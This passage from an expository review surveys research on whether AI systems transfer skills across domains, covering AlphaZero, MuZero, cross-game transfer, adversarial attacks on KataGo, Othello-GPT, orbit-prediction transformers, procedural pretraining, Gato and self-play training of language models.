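The next program, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed AlphaGo Zero's Go-specific features, such as the assumption that a rotated board is equivalent to the original. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in less than two, using thousands of specialised chips to generate the practice games.

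AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game, because its search used them to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move would change the list, and a third uses the list to estimate which moves are good and how the game is likely to end. The search uses only these lists, which do not have to describe the board as long as they lead to accurate predictions.

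| System | What it no longer needed | What it still received | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, play-outs and most hand-designed inputs | The rules of Go | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol; after 40 days of training, 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a later version that used human data |
| AlphaZero | Features specific to Go | The rules of each game | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo. Go: 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |
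| MuZero | The rules inside the search | The legal moves in the current position, and the results or scores | Matched or slightly exceeded AlphaZero at all three board games; beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari video games |

### One algorithm, separate weights

AlphaZero is an algorithm that trains a neural network to play a game through self-play. DeepMind ran it separately for chess, shogi and Go, starting from random weights each time, so the 44 million practice games of chess contributed nothing to the shogi network. Although AlphaZero is sometimes described as a single system that mastered three games, its results do not show that a network trained on one game can play another.

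*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, makes the same distinction and adds that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. In fact, it could not play Go at all without alterations. Each AlphaZero network accepted positions in one fixed format and chose from one fixed list of moves:

| Game | Board | Description of a position | Moves in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
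| Go | 19×19 | 17 grids, or 6,137 numbers | 362 |
| Chess | 8×8 | 119 grids, or 7,616 numbers | 4,672 |
| Shogi | 9×9 | 362 grids, or 29,322 numbers | 11,259 |

Each input grid records one kind of fact, such as where a player's knights stand. The chess network's first layer has weights for 119 grids, but a Go position supplies only 17. An output of the Go network means "place a stone on this point", while an output of the chess network might mean "move the piece on this square three squares forward". Even if an engineer resized the networks so that their inputs and outputs matched in size, the outputs would have no meaning in the new game.

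Nobody could test AlphaGo's skill at chess, which weakens the usual comparison with language models. A language model receives every task as tokens from one vocabulary and answers in the same tokens, so it can at least attempt a chess problem, a contract or a recipe. Much of the visible difference in the range of tasks these systems can attempt comes from this common format, which a system can have without connecting anything it learned from different fields.

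### Moving trained networks between games

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues designed their networks so that differences in format between games no longer prevented transfer. They built the networks entirely from small filters, each of which combines the numbers from a 3×3 patch of the board. A network applies the same filters at every point, so it can play on a board of any size. To estimate the result of the game, it pools its calculations from the whole board into a fixed number of values.

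They also needed to match the inputs and moves of different games. For this they used Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 games in a single language and stores their positions as labelled grids. The transfer worked as follows:

1. Train a network by AlphaZero-style self-play for 20 hours on a source game.
2. Match the grids of the source game to those of the target game. Stones in Hex correspond to stones in Gomoku, for example. Where piece names differ, a program pairs the pieces whose written rules are most alike.
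3. Copy the weights for every matched grid, and set the weights for unmatched grids to zero.
4. Play the transferred network against a network that had trained for 20 hours on the target game itself.
5. Train the transferred network for 20 hours on the target game and compare it with the same kind of opponent again.

Step 4 measures zero-shot transfer, with 300 games for each source-target pair. A win rate of 50% means that training on the source game worked as well as training on the target game itself. This standard is demanding because a network that had carried over some useful knowledge could still lose every game to an opponent trained on the target game.

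Most transfers between distinct games failed by this standard. One group of experiments covered six games in which players try to form a line of stones, and tested every pairing in both directions. In 27 of the 30 tests, the transferred network won less than 5% of its games. All three exceptions were transfers to Connect6, which has the largest board of the six. These examples show the range of results across all the experiments:

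| Source game | Target game | Win rate with no further training | Win rate after 20 hours on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 6% |
| Diagonal Hex, 7×7 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 99% |

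In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. Networks trained on small Hex boards often beat networks trained on the larger board used for the test. The small-board networks had learned principles that held on the larger board, but their opponents had also completed fewer rounds of training in their 20 hours, because games on large boards take longer to simulate. Networks transferred from large boards to small ones usually won less than half their games.

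The most striking result for distinct games, a 97% win rate after transfer from Minishogi to shogi, also needs careful interpretation because the games are close relatives. Minishogi is shogi on a 5×5 board with fewer types of piece. The opponent may also have been weak. A network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has only one type of piece and no way to return captured pieces to the board, won 53% of its shogi games against the network trained on shogi. That would be very surprising if 20 hours of training had produced a competent shogi player. Another 20 hours of training on shogi lowered the Minishogi network's win rate from 97% to 87%, which also suggests that shogi training on this scale was not very productive.

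Misère Hex reverses the usual goal, so the player who completes a chain loses. A network trained on ordinary Hex won none of its Misère Hex games at first, presumably because it kept trying to connect. After 20 hours of training on the new goal, it won 98% of games against the network trained only on Misère Hex. Much of its knowledge of how stones form connections was apparently still useful once it had learned to avoid completing one, which a zero-shot test alone would not have shown. However, the comparison favors the transferred network, which had trained for 40 hours in total, while its opponent had trained for 20. The result shows that learning Hex first helps compared with no extra training, but 20 more hours of Misère Hex might have helped more.

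Transfer from Diagonal Hex to Hex did the clearest harm. Only diagonal connections count in Diagonal Hex and only direct ones count in Hex, so the networks had learned to value links that were useless in Hex. Draws are also common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, which may have disrupted the networks' estimates of who was winning. After 20 hours of training on Hex, 12 of the 30 transferred networks still won less than 40% of their games against networks trained only on Hex, though others won nearly all of theirs.

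Some of this variation is probably chance. Soemers and colleagues repeated the further training with the networks adjusted to equal size. The networks for Hex and Diagonal Hex already had the same number of weights, so for these games the new runs effectively repeated the first ones. The win rate for the transfer from 7×7 Diagonal Hex to 11×11 Hex was 15% the first time and 56% the second. The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure, with skills carrying over well when the rules stayed the same and the board grew, but rarely to a different game without further training.

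These results make it harder to blame AlphaGo's narrowness on its input format alone, because even when the format suited both games, most networks could not apply what they had learned from one to the other without further training. But the benefits after further training show that learning one game can help such networks with another. The networks in the study were also tiny by current standards, with about 180,000 to 3.2 million weights.

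### A superhuman program that lost to circles

Transfer can also fail within a single game. KataGo is a freely available Go program that was trained in the style of AlphaZero and is much stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its weights.

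The adversary let KataGo form a large ring of stones, slowly surrounded it, and captured the entire group. KataGo did not defend the group until it was too late. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one simulated continuation, KataGo still lost 95.7% of games. At ten million visits per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level, it lost 72%.

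The adversary was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Yet its method also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, so Wang and colleagues had found a weakness that several programs shared. Human experts learned to use the method without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with circular groups to its training, and the new versions learned to beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether these versions had learned to handle circular groups in general. A newly trained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. After the developer added examples of this attack too, a different adversary, which made a larger, more oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536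 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tested two defences of their own. First, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which it trained against an adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version beat nearly every attack it had practised against, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. They then replaced KataGo's network of small filters with a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. The transformer version also lost to circular attacks, so the filters were not the cause. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore certain kinds of position.

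People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against. A beginner who knows that a group dies when it has no empty points next to it can apply that rule to a ring of any size or shape. KataGo seems to have lacked a fully general way to judge whether a group was in danger, although its judgement was excellent in almost every position that arises in normal play. GPT-4 had similar trouble with uncommon ciphers.

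The comparison with people is a little unfair, since nobody can search for a grandmaster's weaknesses by playing millions of games against one who never learns from them. Adversarial attacks also test worst-case performance, and KataGo's average performance remained superhuman. Still, the worst case helps show how the skill works. If a program has learned a rule in its general form, changing the shape of the ring should make little difference.

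### New moves and new uses for the algorithm

AlphaGo-type systems can still do more than repeat what they have seen. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which a human would almost never have chosen. The search formula helps explain how a program that began by imitating people could play it. The search explores a move with a low P later, but if its continuations turn out well, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it.

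During self-play, AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that professionals already used, and later favored previously unknown variations. It learned about ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early. AlphaZero found all 12 of the most common human chess openings without training on human games. Each of these discoveries was confined to the game in which the system made it.

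In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that were absent from human games but that another network could learn. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. Four players are a small sample, but the result suggests that AlphaZero's network contained ideas general enough to teach. The transfer was from a machine to people and stayed within chess.

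The algorithm behind AlphaGo-type systems has transferred to much more distant domains than their trained weights have. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor used a version of AlphaZero to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices by treating the search as a single-player game. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, applied the same approach to formal mathematics. It chooses steps in a proof instead of moves in a game, and a proof-checking program called Lean confirms whether the proof is complete. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

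AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that self-play methods and search work beyond board games. Because it used none of AlphaGo's weights, it doesn't show that a network trained on Go has learned anything useful for algebra. AlphaProof combines the two approaches that are usually compared: its network started as a language model with knowledge from text and code, and AlphaZero's method then improved on that knowledge.

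### Why one game gives little reason to share

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo never had to handle two domains with one set of weights. Under the storage argument, sharing a rule saves space only when more than one domain uses it. With a single domain, making a rule available to others adds overhead without saving space, so even a network that was good at finding shared rules would not have benefited from preparing one for chess while it was learning Go.

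The transfer experiments show what narrow training produces, but not what the same networks could learn from broader training. They cannot separate the effect of narrow data from that of self-play, which developers can also use to train language models. AlphaGo differs from a language model in its data, training method, size and input format. To test the effect of data alone, researchers would need to train one network on many games together and keep everything else fixed.

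## Experiments that keep next-token prediction and change the training data

AlphaGo's first network was trained on the same kind of prediction as a language model, yet it could only play Go. Next-token prediction alone is therefore not enough to give a system many skills.

Researchers can keep next-token prediction but replace ordinary text with other data, such as game records or the paths of planets. This lets them separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective (the quantity that training improves). They can also measure transfer by training a network on one kind of sequence and then on another.

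### Networks trained on game records

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of games. The model had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The researchers did not give it the rules or tell it how the squares fit together.

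One version was trained on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time for the version trained on championship games and 0.01% for the version trained on random games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%, although none of the test games were in its training data. Some positions in those games can also arise from other openings, so not every position was new.

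Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network calculates as it processes an input. Here, the probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26% for probes of the same kind on a network with random weights. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe classified one disc as black instead of white, the network's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board, which suggests that the network was using the position to make its predictions.

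Later studies support this result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a simpler probe also works if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. An earlier study by Toshniwal and others (2021), described by Li and colleagues, found similar results in chess. Language models trained on chess transcripts learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to keep track of the board.

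So a network can learn a lot about a game's structure just by predicting moves. But Othello-GPT's 60 tokens cannot represent a chess move or an English sentence, so the model is as confined to its game as AlphaGo was.

### A chess network that learned from an engine

Othello-GPT learned only to make legal moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind trained a much stronger player, for chess, though it did not predict the next move in game records. They took the positions from 10 million online chess games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of about 24 years on a single processor. A transformer with 270 million weights then learned to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. During a game,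 it rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without searching through the moves that could follow.

This is distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another system. The loss is close to that of a language model, since the network assigns probabilities to 128 ranges of winning chances. Ruoss and colleagues compared the network with other players:

| Player | Searches during play | Rating in the study's tournament | Puzzles solved |
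|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used to make the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model | No | Did not take part | 66.5% |

On the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Just 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it must have learned patterns that apply to new positions. The network could not tell a quick win from a slow one when both had nearly a 100% chance of success, and it sometimes switched between plans until it lost a winning advantage. In its online games, the researchers therefore let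 Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in such positions.

The study also included a rare comparison of different objectives on the same games. A smaller network that learned Stockfish's estimates for every legal move solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, while one that learned to predict only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. But the first network had far more training examples, because each position has about 30 legal moves and only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both methods the same number of examples, most of the difference disappeared, so it came mainly from the amount of data rather than the choice of target.

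GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is the only general language model in the table. It played chess worse than the specialised network, with a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess, but it could also write a letter or explain a recipe. Like Othello-GPT, it was originally trained to predict the next token, so something else must explain the difference in their range. The training data is the obvious candidate, since no amount of training on Othello moves could teach a network to write letters. The two models also differ greatly in size, which may affect how much a network can learn from varied data.

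### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Even within a single domain, a network might learn a general rule or a method that works for only one task. Astronomy offers a well-known example. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

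F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the positions of the planets into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next token from 20 billion tokens of this data. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. The researchers then tested what it had learned as follows:

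1. They trained the network further to output the strength of the force on a planet, using examples from about 9,000 simulated systems.
2. They had it predict the force in other systems, at moments similar to those in the examples.
3. They ran a program that searched for a formula relating these predictions to the masses and the distance.
4. They repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems.

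The search found a different formula in each of the five samples, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. If the network had learned Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to predict the force, and the search should have found the same formula each time. The examples didn't cause the failure, because a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and averaged the two most similar examples, led to the correct law in all five samples.

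The formulas are probably strange because the program had to return a formula even though the predictions followed no simple rule, not because the network had stored strange laws. The important result is that the network made excellent predictions of orbits but poor predictions of a closely related quantity.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller test to three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the path of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most results were poor, even though the models' training text contained plenty of physics. The prompt called the values "outcomes" and did not mention force, so the models had to recognise that Newton's law applied. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about language models today.

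### What the Othello network carried over

The same study returned to Othello, with results that are more favourable to transfer than its physics experiments. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to answer new questions about the board from a list of moves. Some networks started with random weights and others had first learned to predict Othello moves. For transformers, the accuracies were:

| Question | Random starting weights | Trained first on Othello moves |
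|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Where does black stand in the count along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped with other questions about the same game, but it didn't help on a harder test. The researchers assigned an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, to each board position and trained the transformer on 100 examples. If the transformer based its new learning on the board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 at this, no better than a transformer without any Othello training. It scored 0.62 at distinguishing different positions, while the untrained one scored 0.84.

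The trained network tended to confuse positions that have the same legal moves. Its score for distinguishing such pairs was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for other pairs. This fits its original task, because a network that only has to predict legal moves gains nothing from distinguishing boards with the same ones. It also limits what the probes in Othello-GPT can establish. A probe can find the whole board in a network's activations even if the network relies on only part of it when learning something new.

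### Replies to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Each of the 7,000 position intervals began with its own random list of numbers, and these numbers did not indicate that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. The network recovered this order only roughly during training, so it lacked the accurate positions needed to calculate distances and a force that depends on them.

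Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse, because small errors build up as the network predicts one position after another. Adding random noise to earlier positions during training largely solved the problem. The method the networks then learned depended on how many earlier positions they received. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly but the force only approximately, and with two positions the reverse was true.

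There is a good reason for this. For short time steps, Newton's laws of motion give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that receives two positions can calculate the first two terms directly, but predicting how the path bends also requires the acceleration. For a planet of fixed mass, acceleration is proportional to force. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, which gave more accurate predictions over long periods.

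This reply weakens the claim that transformers cannot learn the right law, but it doesn't show that the original network learned it. Liu and colleagues replaced next-token prediction with direct prediction of coordinates, so they changed the objective as well as the format of the data. Their planets all orbited the same sun, which left out the effect of different solar masses. They also used probes to check whether the network represented the force internally, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task.

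In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu argues that Kepler's method is a perfectly good model of the world if the only task is predicting orbits. Similarly, people catch balls without solving Newton's equations. Liu suggests that a wider range of tasks would favour Newton's laws, because ellipses don't help with chaotic motion. This agrees with the storage argument for shared rules and is a reason to expect more from varied text than from a single kind of simulation, though the experiments varied the number of positions rather than the range of tasks.

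Another study examined a transformer that was not restricted to two positions. According to a summary from IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, the transformer was trained on the motion of oscillators and calculated the matrix exponential, a standard tool that physicists use to solve the equations for such motion. The system a network predicts and the details of its design therefore seem to affect what it learns from prediction.

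### Adding computer code to the text

The experiments described so far test whether a network trained on narrow data can do anything else. Other experiments add a different kind of data and measure the effect on language or reasoning. Computer code is the most practical example, because developers already include a lot of it in pretraining and many believe it improves reasoning.

*MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, removed one collection of training data at a time and measured how the loss changed on code, mathematics and general knowledge. The main code collection helped with both code and mathematics. The mathematical collections helped mainly with mathematics, and Wikipedia contributed little to either. Transfer between two fields may therefore be stronger in one direction than in the other.

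More code in the training data does not always improve a model's reasoning. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared many existing models and estimated that reasoning in ordinary language benefits most when code makes up 15–25% of the training data. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models with a billion weights did worse on two tests of common sense about the physical world when code made up a larger share of their training data (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), but somewhat better on a test about social situations (0.51).

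These losses may come from having less other text in the training data, rather than from negative transfer. If the total amount of training stays the same, every extra page of code replaces a page of something else, perhaps one about how to pack a suitcase. A model could then do worse on physical common sense because it was trained on less text about the physical world, even if the code itself did no harm.

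### Training on sequences without words

Code contains English words in its comments and names, so some of its benefit could come from ordinary language. Artificial sequences avoid this problem. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 12×12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and its neighbours' states. The researchers generated a new random rule for each sequence and turned the grids into tokens. To predict the next grid, a network has to work out the rule from earlier grids.

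They trained networks with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million of these tokens, and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. These networks usually finished with a perplexity 4–6% lower than networks that skipped the first stage, and they needed less training to reach the same perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a 6% reduction means the loss is about 0.06 nats lower.

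The gain came from more than the extra training. Lee and colleagues gave another network 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages in its first stage, almost ten times as many tokens as the grid-trained network received, yet the grid-trained network still finished with 5% lower perplexity. The effect on reasoning was less consistent. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Performance on a programming test did not improve significantly.

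This is strong evidence for transfer, because the grids contain no facts about any subject in the later text. The network must have learned something more abstract, perhaps a better way to find a rule in the earlier part of a sequence and apply it to the rest. In a doctoral thesis at New York University, Gruver found a related effect in the other direction. Training on text gave language models a preference for simple patterns, which helped them forecast series of numbers.

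*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different artificial sequences improved different skills, which suggests that these benefits are quite specific. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extended the approach to language, code and informal mathematics, and found that the benefits persisted after further fine-tuning.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) examined one such exercise in detail. The exercise imitates a stack, a form of computer memory in which the last item added is the first to be removed. A sequence might add A, add B, remove an item and add C. The network then has to predict that the stack contains A and C. The researchers trained networks with 135 million and 360 million weights, using this exercise for about 1% of the training tokens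 and web text for the rest. They then fine-tuned the networks to answer questions about short documents.

The exercise hardly changed the loss on ordinary text, but it raised scores by up to 3.9 points out of 100 on questions that require a chain of steps, such as finding a film's director and then that director's birthplace. It did not consistently help on questions that compare separate facts, such as which of two films is older. A more specific test can therefore show a transfer effect even when the average loss barely changes.

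Small changes to the exercise made a large difference. When Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first to be removed, the networks did worse than those with no exercise, even though a person would consider the two exercises almost the same. The stack exercise also helped much less when it was mixed in with the text, and not at all when it came afterwards. The networks seem to have gained a particular skill that was useful for later learning rather than a general ability to connect patterns, since the queue should also have helped if the ability were general.

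### One network for text and many games

The most direct way to test the effect of varied data is to train one network on many domains at once. DeepMind did this with Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato learned 604 tasks with a single set of weights. It could play Atari video games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and robot movements into tokens in one sequence, and trained the network to predict the text and the actions.

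Gato could attempt all its tasks because they shared a format and its training data included them. Like the game networks, it learned mainly by prediction, but it could attempt a much wider range of tasks. This is further evidence that the training data determines a model's breadth. It doesn't show whether learning one task helped Gato with others.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book that reviews the results, reports that Gato performed worse than specialist systems that had learned individual tasks by reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence about the effect of learning many tasks together, because those systems were trained by a different method. The book also reports that Gato did better in most cases than a version of itself trained only on the task in question. The exception was the Atari game Boxing.

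Joint training seems to have helped more often than it hurt, though it hurt performance on the one game that the book singles out. The advantage may also have come partly from the amount of training, as with the Hex networks that practised one game before learning another. A fairer test would give each specialist as much training as Gato received in total and report the gain or loss for every game. A successor, *RoboCat* (2023), used similar methods for 253 tasks but covered only robotics, so it could not show whether training on one game helps with another.

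RoboCat's main network had 1.18 billion weights, and the largest network in the experiments with grids had 3 billion. Both are far smaller than the leading language models of 2026. With small networks, researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the whole training run, which would be extremely expensive with a leading model. But the results may not hold at larger sizes, as *The Magic Correlations* warns about its own comparisons of training data.

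It isn't clear whether these benefits would grow or shrink in larger networks. A larger network has more room to store separate copies of a rule, but it can also learn rarer rules that a small network would miss. When Lee and colleagues increased their networks from 1.6 billion to 3 billion weights, the benefit of the grids grew from 4% to 6% on educational web pages. In experiments by Shinnick and colleagues, the benefit of the stack exercise on one set of questions appeared at 135 million weights and had largely disappeared at 360 million.

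## Experiments that train a language model further in one domain and test it in others

Other researchers start with a pretrained language model, which already has knowledge to connect, unlike the small networks trained on grids and stacks. They test the model in several domains, train it further in one, and test it again. If its scores also rise in another domain, the model may have gained knowledge that both domains need, or a habit such as working through cases one by one. It may also have learned only to put its answer where the scoring program reads it.

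### Self-play with a language model

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, came close to repeating AlphaGo's self-play with a language model. They used three games that two players can play in writing: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which has a pack of only three cards) and a simple negotiation over resources. Training repeated these steps:

1. The program chose a game and described the position to the model in words.
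2. The model wrote out its reasoning, followed by a move. The same weights played both sides.
3. At the end of the game, the winning side received a reward of 1 and the losing side −1. A draw gave both sides 0.
4. The program subtracted the average reward that the model had recently earned in that game from that seat. If the first player at tic-tac-toe had been averaging 0.3, a win counted as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3.
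5. The program changed the weights to make the text behind positive results more likely and the text behind negative results less likely.

Without the subtraction in step 4, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on other tests fell.

The training included no mathematics or science problems. Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two that cover science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. (Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number gives the weights in billions.) The average scores, in percent, were:

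| Starting model | Before | After imitating the larger model's games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play raised the smallest Qwen model's average by 10.5 points. Training only on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, produced nearly all of that gain, bringing the average to 43.4. The last two models in the table gained much less. Both had already been trained further, Llama to follow instructions and the DeepSeek model to reason at length.

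Before self-play, the 4-billion-weight base model won 17.5% of its games of tic-tac-toe and 21.5% of its games of Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. A program that moved at random did better, winning 24.5% and 31.3%. The base model was probably failing to state legal moves in the required form. Self-play raised its average win rate over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an instruction-trained model that had not been through SPIRAL already averaged 57.6%. Much of the base model's gain may therefore have come from learning things that any broad further training would have taught it.

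The reward still had to contain useful information. Training against random opponents did not improve the model, and training against a fixed Gemini model produced smaller gains that levelled off as the model learned to exploit that opponent.

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematical solutions, looking for habits that might have carried over. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Case-by-case analysis could plausibly have carried over from poker to mathematics, since a poker player compares folding with calling much as someone solving an equation tries n = 0, then n = 1. But the similar frequencies do not show that it did, because a model could have learned both uses from text.

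The idea that each game teaches its own kind of skill has less support. The model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, another game of chance, against models trained on the other two games. But all three models won between 97.6% and 98.8% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Tricks that work only in the game

A model rewarded only on whether it wins gets the same reward whether it chose a move by sound reasoning or by a useful trick. In poker, it may fold because a low card usually loses, or because it has listed the possible outcomes and compared their expected values. Only the second approach is much use in an exam.

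Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reward the more general kind of reasoning. They had GPT-4 score the reasoning in the games, and replaced SPIRAL's training signal with

signal = game result × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The game result is the reward after the subtraction in step 4. The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning uses abstract methods that would work elsewhere. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. If a win worth 1 relies entirely on a trick and both scores are 0, the signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from the win. If both scores are 1, the same win gives a signal of 1.2. Since φ also multiplies losses, training neither encourages nor discourages reasoning that applies only to the game.

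Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. After this training, the model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of problems from American school competitions, down from 50% before it. Stratagem raised the AMC-23 score to 60% and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by about ten points to 77.9%.

The rerun is consistent with the complaint about tricks but does not prove it. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop from 50% to 45% is a difference of two problems, and SPIRAL's own paper reports a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test. Stratagem also moves further from AlphaGo's method, because it uses GPT-4, a stronger language model, to help decide which reasoning gets credit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4's judgement.

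### New games and a larger teacher

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a greater variety of games would help. They had a language model write 26 new games of placement, betting and negotiation. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions produced different outcomes.

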